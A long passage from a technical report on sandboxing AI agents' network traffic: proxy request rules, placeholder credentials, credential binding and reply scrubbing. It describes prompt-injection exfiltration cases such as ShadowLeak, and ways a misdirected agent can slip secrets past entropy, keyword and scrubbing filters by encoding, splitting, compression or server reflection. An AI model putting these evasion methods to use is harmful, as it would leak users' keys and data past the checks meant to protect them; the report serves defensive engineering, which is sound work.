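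The method is only a rough guide to what a request does. Git, for example, uses POST to download code over HTTPS, so a read-only preset would stop an agent from cloning a repository. But downloads go to a path ending in `git-upload-pack` and uploads to one ending in `git-receive-pack` (the names describe what the server does). A rule that allows POST only to `git-upload-pack` therefore lets the agent clone but not push. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* includes a rule of this kind. A path rule can also limit the agent to particular repositories on a shared code host.

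Operators can combine broad access with deny rules, which take precedence. NVIDIA's example gives an agent read-write access to GitHub's API but is meant to stop it from reviewing pull requests or changing branch protection. The example may not work as written, because its pattern has one asterisk between `/repos/` and `/pulls/`, where GitHub's addresses have two parts, the owner and the repository. If an asterisk matches only one part, as it does in OpenShell's rules for program paths, the deny rule never applies. A mistake in a deny rule silently lets requests through, so it is harder to notice than a mistake in an allow rule, which tends to block legitimate requests.

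Rules on method and path are little help with GraphQL, a query language, because programs usually send every GraphQL request to one address, typically by POST. A request to read a repository's name and a request to delete the repository can differ only in the body. OpenShell therefore parses the body to distinguish queries, which read data, from mutations, which change it. It can also check the root fields, which are the top-level items or actions in the request, such as `createIssue`. An allow rule requires every root field to match, so an agent can't add a forbidden action to a permitted one.

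GraphQL rules can also match an operation's name, but the program that writes the request chooses that name. An agent can therefore avoid a rule against names starting with "Admin", another of NVIDIA's examples, by picking a different name. Some servers also accept a hash that refers to a stored query. The hash doesn't show what the query does, so OpenShell refuses such requests by default and lets operators register the ones they trust.

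### Logging a violation or blocking it

OpenShell can apply its request rules in two modes. In "audit" mode, the default, the proxy logs violations but still forwards the requests. In "enforce" mode, it blocks them and returns an error. NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode to check the rules against real traffic before switching. The proxy refuses connections to unlisted hosts in both modes.

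The default mode is easy to overlook. One of NVIDIA's sample policies sets enforce mode for GitHub's API but sets no mode for the npm registry, which it marks "read-only". Under the documented default, the proxy would log an attempt to publish a package on npm but allow it. An investigator could use the log, but the files could already be public.

### When the proxy and the server disagree

A rule protects a server only if the proxy and the server interpret the request the same way. OSV's *L7 policy bypass via unnormalized HTTP path matching* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, describes a failure in Calico, a networking and security component for Kubernetes. Calico's optional HTTP rules compared the raw path with a permitted prefix. The server then simplified the path, for example by resolving segments that mean "go up one folder", and served a page outside the prefix. To avoid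 this, a proxy should simplify the path, check the result and forward exactly what it checked.

Request bodies cause similar problems. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists a flaw in Skipper, a proxy developed by the retailer Zalando, that affected versions up to 0.26.8. Skipper could give its rules an empty document instead of the real body. A rule that refused any request with a forbidden field would then find no such field and allow the request, whereas a rule that required a permitted value would refuse it.

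These mistakes are common. CIRCL's *CWE-444* lists 627 vulnerabilities in which an intermediary and a server interpret a web request differently. One from June 2026 might have let attackers bypass body inspection in Amazon's web firewall by fragmenting their requests.

### Why read-only access still leaks

A read-only rule still permits a GET request with a secret in its URL, and the receiving site will commonly log that URL (OpenAI, *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*, 2026).

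ShadowLeak, an attack on OpenAI's Deep Research agent, extracted data by getting the agent to open a web page, which a read-only rule permits. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero click ShadowLeak vulnerability* describes an email titled "Restructuring Package – Action Items" with instructions in white text. They told the agent to find the employee's full name and address in the inbox and open a supposed employee lookup page on the attacker's server. The researchers said the attack left no network evidence for the business customer to find, so a proxy on the customer's network would not have caught it.

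Read-only rules are more useful on approved hosts whose logs the attacker can't read. A secret in a GET request to GitHub normally reaches only GitHub, while a POST could publish it in a comment. The rules don't help with `webhook.site` or prefilled Google Forms, where a GET is enough to deliver data to an outsider.

An operator could go further and allow only complete addresses from a fixed list, so that the agent can't insert a secret into an address. But an attacker can assign one address to each character and have the agent spell out the secret by visiting them in order, much as in CamoLeak. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests caching replies or refusing repeat visits within a session, and acknowledges that limited leaks would remain. Even if an agent visits each of 64 addresses only once, it can do so in 64! different orders,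 enough to encode about 296 bits, which is more than a 256-bit encryption key.

### Scanning for secrets

A decrypting proxy can also search the request for data that shouldn't leave. Many services start their keys with a fixed prefix, such as `sk-`, which a pattern can match. A keyword filter looks for words like "password" or "token". For keys with no such prefix or word, some filters measure how random a string looks.

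The usual measure is Shannon entropy. If the *i*-th distinct character makes up a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the string, the entropy in bits per character is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A string of one repeated character has an entropy of 0. Entropy is highest when all *n* characters are different. Each share is then 1/*n*, and *H* equals log<sub>2</sub> *n*. A 16-character string therefore can't exceed log<sub>2</sub> 16 = 4 bits per character. A hexadecimal key also can't exceed 4 bits per character, however long it is, because hexadecimal uses only 16 characters.

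The entropy filter in the Silent Egress experiment blocked values in the address with more than 10 characters and an entropy above 4.0 bits. It could never have blocked a value of 11 to 16 characters, or a hexadecimal key of any length, because neither can have an entropy above 4.0. Lan and colleagues say typical API keys measure 4.5 to 5.5 bits, but a string needs at least 23 different characters to reach 4.5 and at least 46 to reach 5.5.

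Their own example secret, `SECRET_API_KEY_12345`, falls below the threshold. It has 20 characters. The letter E and the underscore each appear three times, and 14 other characters appear once:

$$H = 14 \cdot \tfrac{1}{20}\log_2 20 + 2 \cdot \tfrac{3}{20}\log_2 \tfrac{20}{3} \approx 3.03 + 0.82 = 3.85$$

The filter would have let this whole key through, but it would have blocked the harmless search "how to install python packages behind a proxy", which has an entropy of 4.05 by the same formula.

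Lan and colleagues nevertheless report no leaks in the 30 runs with the entropy filter. They also report no attempts, so the filter had nothing to block. They suggest that the model avoids high-entropy values when such monitoring is active. But the filter checked requests only when the agent made them, and its description doesn't indicate that the model knew about it. If these runs used the example secret, the model also had no high-entropy value to avoid. Something else probably prevented the attempts, and the absence of leaks is not evidence that entropy filters work.

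The keyword result has a similar problem. The model attempted the theft in about 7 of 30 runs with that filter, compared with all 30 with no defense. Lan and colleagues think the model sometimes encoded or reformatted the secret. But an encoded secret that got past the filter would have reached the attacker's server and counted as a leak, and they recorded no leaks.

The experiment also can't show how often such filters raise false alarms. Its reported false positive rate of 0% comes from control runs on harmless pages, which measured whether the agent contacted the attacker's server, not whether a filter blocked legitimate requests.

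### Encoding, splitting and volume

An agent with a shell can change the form of the data before sending it. *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (Willison, 2023) describes an attack that had ChatGPT encode data, for example in base64, and put it in an image's address. Base64 writes any data using letters, digits and a few symbols. A scanner can decode base64 before searching, but planted text can tell the agent to encrypt the data with a key that the scanner doesn't have. Encrypted data usually has high entropy, but a scanner that blocks high-entropy data would also block compressed files that agents legitimately send. The agent can also rewrite the encrypted data in hexadecimal, which keeps its entropy from exceeding a threshold of 4.0 bits per character.

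Splitting the secret also defeats the entropy filter. The four-character fragments in Silent Egress can't exceed 2 bits of entropy per character, and the filter ignored values that short anyway. A fragment such as `PI_K` matches no key pattern or keyword.

Lan and colleagues propose looking for patterns across requests, but they didn't test this. A proxy could join the values a session has sent to each host and scan the combined text. That would catch a secret sent as plain fragments in order. The proxy could also look for numbered fragments, like those in their example. An agent could avoid both checks by encrypting the secret before splitting it.

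They also propose limiting the rate of requests in each session. These limits don't depend on recognising the data. If a session may send 100 requests with 2,000 characters of content each, at most 200,000 characters can leave in that content, which is about 150 kilobytes of data in base64. That is too little to steal a large customer database in one session, but a 20-character key can be sent in five requests of four characters each. A limit low enough to protect the key would stop most ordinary work.

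Another approach is to check where the data came from instead of what it looks like. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes Safe Url, which is designed to detect when a request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. It then either blocks the request or asks the user to confirm it. Lan and colleagues suggest labelling text from web pages as untrusted and passing the label on to any tool call the text influences. If a coding agent reads documentation all day, almost every command it runs could soon carry the label.

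### What decryption costs

Some programs pin certificates, meaning they accept only a particular certificate or CA and ignore the sandbox's trust store, so they won't connect through a decrypting proxy. Some servers also require the client's own certificate, which the proxy doesn't have. OpenShell lets an operator skip decryption for such hosts, but the proxy then relays traffic it can't read, so it can't apply request rules.

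Claude Code users face similar exceptions on macOS, where tools such as GitHub's `gh` and Google's `gcloud` may fail to verify certificates inside the sandbox. Anthropic's documentation suggests running these tools outside the sandbox with the user's full access. For users with their own decrypting proxy, it instead suggests a setting that weakens the sandbox's network isolation.

A proxy also can't apply web rules to protocols it doesn't parse, such as many database protocols. Codex's proxy accepts some of this traffic through SOCKS5, a general method for relaying connections. According to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex's limited mode turns SOCKS5 off because the proxy can't inspect SOCKS5 traffic. OpenShell can inspect text messages on WebSockets (long-lived connections that begin as web requests), but it relays binary messages without inspecting them.

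Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic to insert credentials, but it does not check the traffic's content. Users who want content checks can substitute their own proxy. Claude Code's domain lists, approval prompts and local-address check do not apply to traffic sent to that proxy, so it needs its own allowlist.

Finally, anyone who controls a decrypting proxy can read all the traffic it decrypts. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this risk in routers that forward agents' requests to model providers. A malicious router could copy credentials, alter a shell command in the model's reply before the harness runs it, or replace a package name with that of a malicious look-alike. It could also act only on a chosen trigger, so that an auditor's tests would find nothing. Someone who broke into an egress proxy that decrypts model traffic could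 do the same.

Xie and colleagues' remedy, AEGIS, handles the plain text inside a hardware enclave, a protected region that even the machine's operator can't read. Client-side software verifies the enclave's code before sending the request. In their tests, AEGIS blocked all four classes of attack they considered and added about six milliseconds per request. Its trusted code is only 851 lines long, partly because it passes requests on unchanged. An egress proxy has to parse requests and decide whether to allow them, so its enclave code would be larger and harder to audit.

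A simpler way to reduce the exposure is to decrypt only traffic to the hosts that need request rules, although domain fronting may then work through the other hosts. The operator should also keep credentials, query strings and bodies out of the proxy's logs, so that attackers can't steal secrets from the logs too.

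## Placeholder credentials: how the proxy supplies a secret the agent never holds

A proxy that decrypts requests can also change them, which lets an operator keep real keys out of the agent's environment. Programs normally read a service's key from an environment variable or a file, and any command the agent runs can usually read it too. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes two such cases among nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's shell start-up file contained 12 keys, including a GitHub token and credentials for Amazon's model service. Another agent kept all its credentials in a file that every program on the machine could read.

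With placeholder credentials, those files and variables contain only stand-ins for keys that the proxy holds.

### The steps of a replacement

Suppose a coding agent needs a GitHub token:

1. The operator gives the real token to a proxy outside the sandbox and specifies which requests may carry it.
2. Inside the sandbox, the variable `GITHUB_TOKEN` contains a made-up string. Deno, a company that rents out sandboxes for AI-written code, uses strings that start with `DENO_SECRET_PLACEHOLDER_`.
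3. A program in the sandbox reads the variable and puts the string in a request, as it would with a real token.
4. The proxy decrypts the request, finds the placeholder and checks the request against the operator's rules.
5. If the request passes, the proxy swaps in the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

GitHub receives an ordinary authenticated request. Unless a server returns the real token in a reply, the token never enters the sandbox, so the agent can't print it or write it to a file.

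Most programs need no changes to work with a placeholder, but some won't start if a key has the wrong format. The *Credential proxy* documentation for fnox, a tool that supplies secrets to programs, explains how to choose a placeholder that starts with `ghp_`, as many GitHub tokens do.

A placeholder can be easy to guess, because it works only through the sandbox's own proxy. microsandbox's *Sandboxes that lie about their secrets* describes a system that uses predictable ones, such as `$MSB_OPENAI_API_KEY`. A developer who finds that string in a log can tell which key it represents, but an outsider who receives it learns which services the agent can use.

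### Fly.io's Tokenizer

The cloud company Fly.io built an early version of this scheme for an ordinary web application. The application had to call other companies' services, but Fly.io's engineers trusted it less than any other part of their system. Toews (2023), in *Tokenized Tokens*, explains why storing the keys for those services in a secrets manager wasn't enough. Most of the keys were bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. The application had to read a token into memory to use it, so an attacker who took over the application could read it too.

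Fly.io's solution was a small proxy called Tokenizer, which holds a private decryption key. Fly.io encrypts each secret for an outside service so that only Tokenizer can decrypt it, and the application stores the encrypted copy. To call a service, the application sends its request through Tokenizer with the encrypted secret in an extra header. Tokenizer decrypts the secret, puts it in the header the service expects and forwards the request. Tokenizer doesn't need a database of secrets because each request includes the encrypted secret. Deno's proxy has to look up the real secret because Deno's placeholder doesn't contain it, even in encrypted form.

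The name comes from payment cards. An online shop can store a token in place of a customer's card number, while the payment processor keeps the number and charges the card when the shop presents the token. Someone who steals the shop's database doesn't get any card numbers.

Encryption alone did not stop an attacker who controlled the application from sending a request through Tokenizer to their own server, and Tokenizer would insert the decrypted secret. Fly.io therefore added an option to restrict each secret to a list of hosts. According to the project's description on pkg.go.dev (2023), the encrypted secret also specifies how the client must identify itself, so a stolen copy is not enough to use Tokenizer.

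Deno released its sandbox in February 2026. In *Introducing Deno Sandbox*, Willison (2026) called the sandbox's handling of secrets his favourite feature and noted that Tokenizer used the same pattern.

### Replacing a placeholder or writing a fixed header

Some proxies insert the credential without looking for a placeholder. Docker's proxy overwrites the authentication header for services it recognises, whatever the environment variable contains, according to Docker's *Credentials*. The variable needs a value such as `proxy-managed` only because some programs won't start without one.

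The hosting company Vercel also adds a fixed header in its sandboxes and lets the operator change the rule while a sandbox runs. An operator can supply a token while the sandbox downloads private code, then remove the token and block the network before running anything untrusted. E2B, another sandbox provider, looks up the secret's current value for each request, so the operator can replace it without restarting the sandbox.

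A fixed header prevents the agent from using an attacker's account, but it also authenticates every program that can reach the service, including a malicious package, without the program having to find a token. Placeholders are only slightly better, because such a package can usually read the placeholder from the environment variable.

Placeholders are more useful when a service expects its key somewhere unusual. Telegram, for example, expects a bot's token in the URL path. NVIDIA's *Providers* describes how OpenShell can replace a placeholder in a path, a query parameter or a header. HTTP Basic authentication sends the username and password in a header encoded in base64, which hides the placeholder from a plain text search. OpenShell decodes the header, replaces the placeholder and encodes the result again.

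The proxy can't replace a placeholder with the real key when the request doesn't include the key. Programs that call Amazon's cloud sign each request with a secret key and send only the signature, so a program with a placeholder would produce an invalid signature. OpenShell's proxy therefore signs these requests again with the real key. Docker does something similar for SSH, where programs in the sandbox can request signatures from the user's machine but can't copy the private key.

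### Credential binding

The rule that determines where a secret may go is its credential binding. A full binding has five parts:

$$b = (s, h, M, P, q)$$

Here *s* is the secret, *h* is the host, *M* is the set of permitted methods, *P* is the set of permitted paths and *q* is the position in the request, such as the Authorization header. The proxy inserts *s* into a request *r* only if

$$\text{host}(r) = h, \quad \text{method}(r) \in M, \quad \text{path}(r) \in P$$

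and the placeholder is at position *q*. A binding that omits one of these conditions allows every value of it.

Where the placeholder appears in a request matters even when the request goes to the right host. If the proxy replaced placeholders anywhere in a request, an agent could post a public comment containing the placeholder, and the proxy would replace it with the real token, making the token public.

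An example in fnox's documentation uses all five parts. It allows a GitHub token in the Authorization header of GET, POST and PATCH requests to `api.github.com`, for paths under `/repos/example/`. Suppose an agent sends three requests with the placeholder in that header:

| Request | Result at the proxy | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| GET `api.github.com/repos/example/app/issues` | Every condition holds, so the proxy inserts the token | The real token |
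| POST `collect.test/upload` | No rule covers the host, so the proxy refuses the request | Nothing |
| POST `api.github.com/gists` | The path is outside the rule, so the proxy doesn't insert the token | At most the placeholder |

In the second case, the attacker's server gets nothing because fnox by default refuses connections to hosts that have no rule. In its "permissive" mode, fnox would let the connection through, and the server would receive the placeholder and any files the agent had attached.

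The third request tries to create a gist, a piece of text that GitHub can publish at a separate URL. With the real token, the agent could publish a private file under the user's name. If a proxy forwards the request with the placeholder still in it, GitHub receives the file's text but rejects the login, so it doesn't publish the gist. OpenShell's proxy rejects such a request when its path is outside the token's binding, so GitHub receives nothing.

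### What each product binds

Most products bind fewer than five parts. The table compares their documented bindings:

| Product | Host | Method and path | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's `domain_secrets` | One domain per entry | Any | Intended for authorization headers |
| Deno Sandbox | A list of hosts | Any | No limit stated |
| Docker, known services | A preset list for each service | Any | The service's authentication header |
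| Docker, custom secrets | One or more hosts, with wildcards | Any | Anywhere in the request |
| OpenShell | Hosts and ports | Path bound; separate rules can limit the method | Headers, query and path; some bodies if enabled |
| fnox | One exact domain per rule | Both bound | One header |

In OpenAI's hosted shell, the model sees a placeholder name such as `$API_KEY`. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes a proxy that runs beside the container, handles all its outgoing requests and inserts the real value. OpenAI intends these secrets for domains already on the request's allowlist. Each secret is bound to a whole domain, so the agent can use a GitHub token for anything the token permits on that domain. The operator therefore has to limit the token's permissions at GitHub.

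Deno treats secrets and network access as separate settings, and its sandboxes can reach any host by default. A developer who binds an OpenAI key to `api.openai.com` without setting an allowlist protects the key, but an agent can still send the user's files to any host.

Docker's preset domain lists save work but can change. Its GitHub service covered two domains in May 2026, and by August Docker listed six, including `gist.github.com`. An operator who wants a narrower limit would need a custom secret, which Docker still calls experimental and which can end up anywhere in a request.

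OpenShell separately checks that the network policy allows the program to contact the destination and that the binding allows the credential to go there. The built-in GitHub binding covers `api.github.com` and `github.com`. If the agent sends the placeholder to another host that the network policy allows, the proxy returns an error with the reason `credential_endpoint_mismatch`. Binding credentials to hosts appears to be fairly new. NVIDIA's May 2026 documentation described rejecting placeholders that the proxy could not resolve, but not limiting each credential to particular hosts. In the later version, all fixed credentials in one provider profile share that profile's hosts, so an operator should put unrelated keys in separate profiles.

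If the proxy doesn't check the real server's certificate, someone who redirects the connection could collect the token despite the binding. fnox verifies the certificate before inserting a secret, and microsandbox can require the same check. An operator can test any of these products with a worthless secret by pointing an approved name at a test server that has an invalid certificate.

### Placeholders in the wrong place

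A placeholder sent to the wrong host could be harmless or a sign of an attack. One harmless example from microsandbox is a monitoring tool that uploads a record of everything the agent did, including headers with placeholders in them. The proxy should let the upload through with the placeholders unchanged. But if an installation script tries to send a publishing key to an unknown host while building software for release, blocking the request isn't enough, because the script may also have tampered with the software. In that case, microsandbox can shut down the whole sandbox.

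*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a stricter system that runs each agent in a virtual machine with no network card. It binds each secret to exact hosts and one header, and verifies the server's certificate. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, the proxy blocks it and records the attempt. The proxy also checks this traffic for the real secret, in plain text and several common encodings, in case a copy has reached the sandbox another way.

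The first version of the system passed all 13 of its developer's end-to-end tests, one of which confirmed that the proxy inserted a secret for the right host and blocked it in the wrong header. By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic to approved hosts that have no secret bound to them. A placeholder could therefore still reach one of these hosts, but the real secret couldn't, provided it had never entered the sandbox.

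OpenShell also reports a security finding when a program sends a credential to the wrong place, but it doesn't record the secret or the placeholder. These reports are worth investigating because a program has few legitimate reasons to send a GitHub token to another company.

### Tokens issued during a session

Many services issue tokens when a user logs in. With OAuth, a common login system, a program typically receives a short-lived access token and sometimes a refresh token that it can exchange for new access tokens. If the agent's program handles the login, it receives the real tokens inside the sandbox instead of placeholders.

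Fly.io wrote a second small program, SSOkenizer, to handle the login and give the application only an encrypted token. OpenShell keeps the refresh token outside the sandbox and uses it to obtain new access tokens, which the agent also sees only as placeholders. Docker runs the login on the user's machine for several agents, but some add-on packages can turn on a "passthrough" setting that sends the real tokens into the sandbox. Docker's protected login also doesn't support third-party agents, so a user who logs in through one leaves a real token in the sandbox.

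### The Corvic experiment

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested one of these systems, Security Vault, from inside its sandbox. They work for Corvic AI, which makes the system. A connector in Security Vault is a stored record containing a service's address, its secret and the header the secret belongs in. Code written by the agent receives only the connector's name, and the vault then adds the header to requests for that service.

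The researchers ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, one with a connector for FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and one with a connector for GitHub.

The test's positive control was a request to GitHub that needed the credential. The code supplied no token, but GitHub still returned the user's identity. The negative controls were requests that should not carry the credential. Echo services, which return whatever request they receive, sent back no authorization header, and OpenAI's API reported that authentication was missing. Without the positive control, a sandbox with no network connection could have passed the search for leaked credentials.

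The researchers also searched the sandbox for secrets. Its 20 environment variables contained none, and the 12 usual credential files they looked for did not exist. Requests to two cloud metadata servers timed out. All 16 probes they scored had the expected result.

The FRED connector failed because its record put the key in an Authorization header, but FRED requires it as a URL query parameter. FRED therefore returned an error saying the key was missing. The researchers treated this as a functional fault, not a security failure. The 16 passes include the successful GitHub call but apparently exclude the FRED call.

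The fault also makes the FRED experiment weaker evidence. That connector never authenticated successfully, so the echo services may have received no credential because the vault wasn't attaching one to any request. The GitHub experiment is more convincing because its connector worked on the right host and sent no credential to the others.

Even so, a company ran these tests on its own product, with only a few probes and no repeated trials. Kenney and colleagues didn't test redirects or an approved server that an attacker had taken over. A vault that kept the header when a request was redirected to another host would expose the key, and none of these probes would have detected it.

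### What a thief gets

An attacker who copies every variable and file from a properly configured sandbox gets placeholders, which GitHub or OpenAI will reject if the attacker sends them from another computer. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes these placeholders as tokens that work only behind the trusted proxy. Maiti notes that an attacker who takes over an agent in the healthcare system can use the proxy but doesn't get the keys. The attacker can still misuse the agent's access until the operator shuts the sandbox down. The operator doesn't have to find and replace every key the agent could use.

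A placeholder keeps the real key from the agent only if the agent can't reach another copy. fnox isn't a sandbox, so a program running under the user's account can get the real secret from it. fnox therefore recommends running untrusted agents in a container or virtual machine that can't reach the secret store. Project folders can also contain keys, so Tracekit Box leaves common credential files out of the copy it gives the agent, and won't start if another file contains the value of a bound secret.

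Some keys may have to stay inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* covers agents that run on a customer's own machines, where the software that carries out commands needs a key to connect to OpenAI. Code written by the agent can read that key, so OpenAI limits the key to connecting environments and advises customers to keep their main application key elsewhere.

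## How secrets and data still leave when the agent holds only placeholders

A proxy that holds an agent's keys has to send them to other companies' servers at the agent's request, and a misdirected agent can write those requests to suit an attacker. It can try to change where the real key goes, get a server to send the key back, or use the key through the proxy without seeing it. It can also ignore the keys and steal files, or look for where the proxy gets its secrets.

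### Loose binding

Suppose a harness has a tool for web requests and lets the model write `$API_KEY` wherever a request needs a key. If the harness fills in the key before checking the destination, the key goes to whatever address the model chooses, and text planted in a web page can supply that address. Checking the address against a general allowlist before sending the request only partly fixes this, because the list may include hosts that have nothing to do with the key.

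The remedy is to insert the secret only after checking the request. dvergr's *Boundary secret injection* describes this order for a system in which agents reach the web only through one trusted function. The function applies the domain policy and blocks internal addresses. It then confirms that the secret may go to this host and in this part of the request before inserting the real value. If a check fails, it raises an error and sends nothing. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that likewise fills in placeholders only after it has authorised the call.

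A correct order doesn't help if the operator never limits where a secret may go. Daytona rents out sandboxes, and its documentation, *Secrets*, explains that a secret stored without a host list works for every host, so code in the sandbox can send it to an attacker's server. Daytona recommends a list for every secret but doesn't require one. Anyone allowed to create sandboxes can attach the organisation's secrets to them, so the person using a secret may not know that a colleague left out the list. Requiring at least one host would be safer.

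Daytona, like Docker, accepts wildcards in a secret's host list. A wildcard for a shared domain is worse there than in an allowlist, because anyone who can get a subdomain could receive the real key.

A server's reply sometimes names the next destination. For example, a container image registry may tell a program to log in at a separate address. If a proxy sent the password to any address named in such a reply, the registry could direct the password anywhere. By default, Docker's proxy accepts only login servers on the registry's own host and a few built-in pairings. For any other login server, the operator must enter the exact HTTPS address, and even an extra slash at the end of the path prevents a match.

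Redirects cause a similar problem when a trusted function makes the request itself. The function adds the key and contacts the approved server. If that server redirects the request to another host, the function's web library may send the same headers there. Many libraries drop the standard Authorization header when the host changes, but they may keep a custom header that holds a key. dvergr lists disabling redirects or checking each one as future work.

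### Reflection

Reflection means that a server includes a value from the request in its reply. Binding a key to a host doesn't prevent this, because the key goes to the right server and then comes back into the sandbox. The agent can then send it anywhere the allowlist permits.

Echo services such as httpbin reflect requests on purpose, so that developers can see which headers their programs send. Other servers do it by accident, when an error message repeats the rejected input. A server can also store a value and return it later. If the proxy fills in placeholders everywhere, an agent can create a record with the placeholder in its description and then read the real key back from that record.

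The placeholder's position in the request therefore matters a great deal. A service uses the authentication header to identify the caller and seldom has a reason to store or display it. The request body contains names, comments and documents, which the service is supposed to store and display. Replacing placeholders there with real secrets lets an agent recover the key through almost any feature that allows it to write text and read it back. URLs carry an intermediate risk, because error pages and links to further results can repeat them.

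Most products now avoid inserting secrets into request bodies. Daytona and Novita AI, another sandbox provider, insert them only in headers. By December 2026, Docker had restricted custom secrets to named headers. microsandbox replaces placeholders in bodies and query parameters only if the operator enables it. By contrast, agentkernel, a tool that runs coding agents in small virtual machines, replaces placeholders in both headers and bodies.

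Because of this restriction, Daytona's secrets don't work with services that accept a key only in the body or the URL. If a service needs its key in the body, an operator could allow substitution in only one field on one path, such as the login page, instead of throughout the body.

#### The argument over Deno's design

After Deno released its sandbox in February 2026, users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, argued about reflection, the risk that sandboxed code could get an approved server to return the real secret. Thomas Ptacek, an engineer at Fly.io, which built Tokenizer, argued that the design's safety depends on which parts of a request the proxy may fill in. Deno replied that it replaces placeholders only in headers.

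That answers much of the objection, because an agent can no longer have the proxy write the secret into a comment or description. But it doesn't cover a server that returns the headers it receives. Deno's *Security* guide doesn't mention the header restriction or filtering responses, so a developer relying on it alone would have no documented protection against an approved host that returns the key.

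#### OpenAI's example

OpenAI's documentation for its hosted shell demonstrates secrets with an echo service. The example binds the value `debug-secret-123` to `httpbin.org`, then has the model call that site's header page with `$API_KEY` in the Authorization header and report the response.

OpenAI states that real values "don't appear in model-visible context". But httpbin returns the headers it receives, so the secret stays out of that context only if something removes it from the reply. OpenAI doesn't describe such a filter or show the expected output. If a filter cleaned only the text passed to the model, a program in the container could still read the secret from the reply and send it to another approved host.

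A developer can run this example with a worthless secret. If the real value comes back, no effective filter is in place. If the placeholder comes back, it could mean either that the proxy filtered the reply or that it never inserted the secret. Daytona therefore recommends testing substitution with an authenticated call to a real service, like the positive control in the Corvic experiment.

#### Discord and BotGhost

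BotGhost, a service for building Discord bots without writing code, stores a token for each bot it runs. In 2025, a video showed how attackers could extract these tokens. The flaw potentially affected thousands of bots, according to GamingHQ's *Discord Faces Backlash Over Bot Ghost Shutdown Threats After Security Report* (2025).

The developer of StartIT, which also hosts bots for customers, put most of the blame on BotGhost for failing to clean user input and for running different customers' bots in one shared environment. He also criticised Discord, whose API returned a bot's token in plain text when the bot updated its own profile. Discord had not documented this behaviour.

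The case shows that restricting a secret to one header may not be enough. Unless the proxy filtered replies, an agent with only a placeholder for its Discord token could have received the real token in the reply to an ordinary profile change. StartIT doesn't claim that the attackers used this reply, and nothing in its account suggests that BotGhost used placeholders, so the case isn't a demonstrated attack on a placeholder system.

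INCIBE's *CVE-2025-65957* (2025) describes a different kind of leak in another Discord bot, Core Bot. Its error handling and configuration summaries could reveal API keys loaded from its environment variables. Placeholders would have helped, because the summaries would have contained only the placeholders.

### Scrubbing replies

Many proxies search replies for the real secret and replace it with the placeholder before passing them to the sandbox. This scrubbing works well when a reply accidentally contains an exact copy of the secret, but it is less reliable when the agent is trying to obtain it.

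varlock's *Credential proxy* documentation is frank about this. varlock is a tool that supplies secrets to programs, much like fnox, and its filter looks for exact copies in small, uncompressed text replies. It passes along compressed replies and those over 2 MB without checking them. The program making the request can ask for compression, so a misdirected agent can choose a reply that the filter won't read. varlock advises users to assume that an agent can recover a secret from any approved host that returns it.

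A stricter proxy can keep compression from hiding secrets in replies. Ghosh's Tracekit Box asks hosts that receive secrets for uncompressed replies. Docker's proxy returns an error if it doesn't support a reply's encoding. Both also refuse partial replies, in which a server sends only a requested range of bytes. Otherwise an agent could fetch the secret in two pieces, and neither piece would match the whole value.

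Encoded copies are harder to recognise. Base64 converts three bytes at a time, so the result depends on where the secret starts in the input. `KEY` on its own becomes `S0VZ`, but `aKEY` becomes `YUtFWQ==`, so a filter that looks only for `S0VZ` would miss it. This matters for HTTP Basic authentication, where the length of the username shifts the password's position.

The table compares what these proxies document about replies.

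| Product | What the filter recognises | Documented limits |
|---|---|---|
| varlock | Exact copies in uncompressed text up to 2 MB | Misses encoded or partial copies; passes compressed and larger replies unchecked |
| Docker, custom secrets | Exact, JSON-escaped, percent-encoded and base64 forms | Doesn't inspect WebSocket messages; can miss other changes, such as splitting |
| Tracekit Box | The same forms as Docker, plus hexadecimal | Doesn't filter encrypted connections that the proxy doesn't decrypt |
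| Novita AI | The real value in supported formats | Only "attempts" the replacement |
| Daytona | The real value | None stated |

The server has the plain text of the secret and can return it in an altered form. It could split a key across two fields or show all but its last character, and a search for the whole value would find nothing. Daytona's claim that code in the sandbox can never read the real value, even if the server returns it, is therefore too strong. So is dvergr's claim that a single scrub is complete because the agent never holds the plain text.

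Docker's filter can also miss a secret that comes back in a later reply, because it runs only when the proxy has inserted a custom secret into the current request. Suppose a service records request headers and later displays them on a page that requires no secret. Docker would filter the reply to the agent's original request, which carried the secret. It wouldn't filter the page, because the agent's request for it carries no secret, even though the page contains one. Searching every reply for every secret would catch exact copies, but the proxy would have to decrypt more traffic.

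Scrubbing is therefore a useful backup for secrets bound to hosts that normally don't return them. An operator shouldn't bind a valuable key to an echo service and rely on the filter. Before binding a key to any other service, it is worth sending a few invalid requests with a dummy key to see what the error messages contain.

### Use without possession

An agent doesn't need to read a key to misuse it. If a GitHub token can delete a repository and the proxy's rules allow the request, a misdirected agent that holds only a placeholder can still delete the repository. GitHub receives a valid token from the proxy, and nothing in the request shows that the instruction came from a stranger's web page.

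Websites have long had a similar problem with login cookies. A site can mark a cookie "HttpOnly", which prevents scripts on its pages from reading it, so a malicious script can't copy the cookie and use it later on another computer. But the browser still attaches the cookie to requests, so the script can send messages or change settings as the user while it runs on the page. Placeholders similarly prevent an agent from copying a credential but not from misusing it.

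Kenney and colleagues recognise this limit in Corvic's vault. They score risks out of 25, and the vault reduces the risk of sending a key to the wrong host from 20 to 4. It reduces the risk from a connector with too many permissions only from 20 to 15, because storing a token in a vault doesn't remove its write access. The scores are the vault maker's own judgements, not measurements, but the difference between the two reductions makes sense.

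#### Narrower permissions

The most effective remedy is to issue a token with fewer permissions. For an agent that reviews code, a token that can read one repository is usually enough. The service enforces that limit on every route, including any the operator forgot to block at the proxy.

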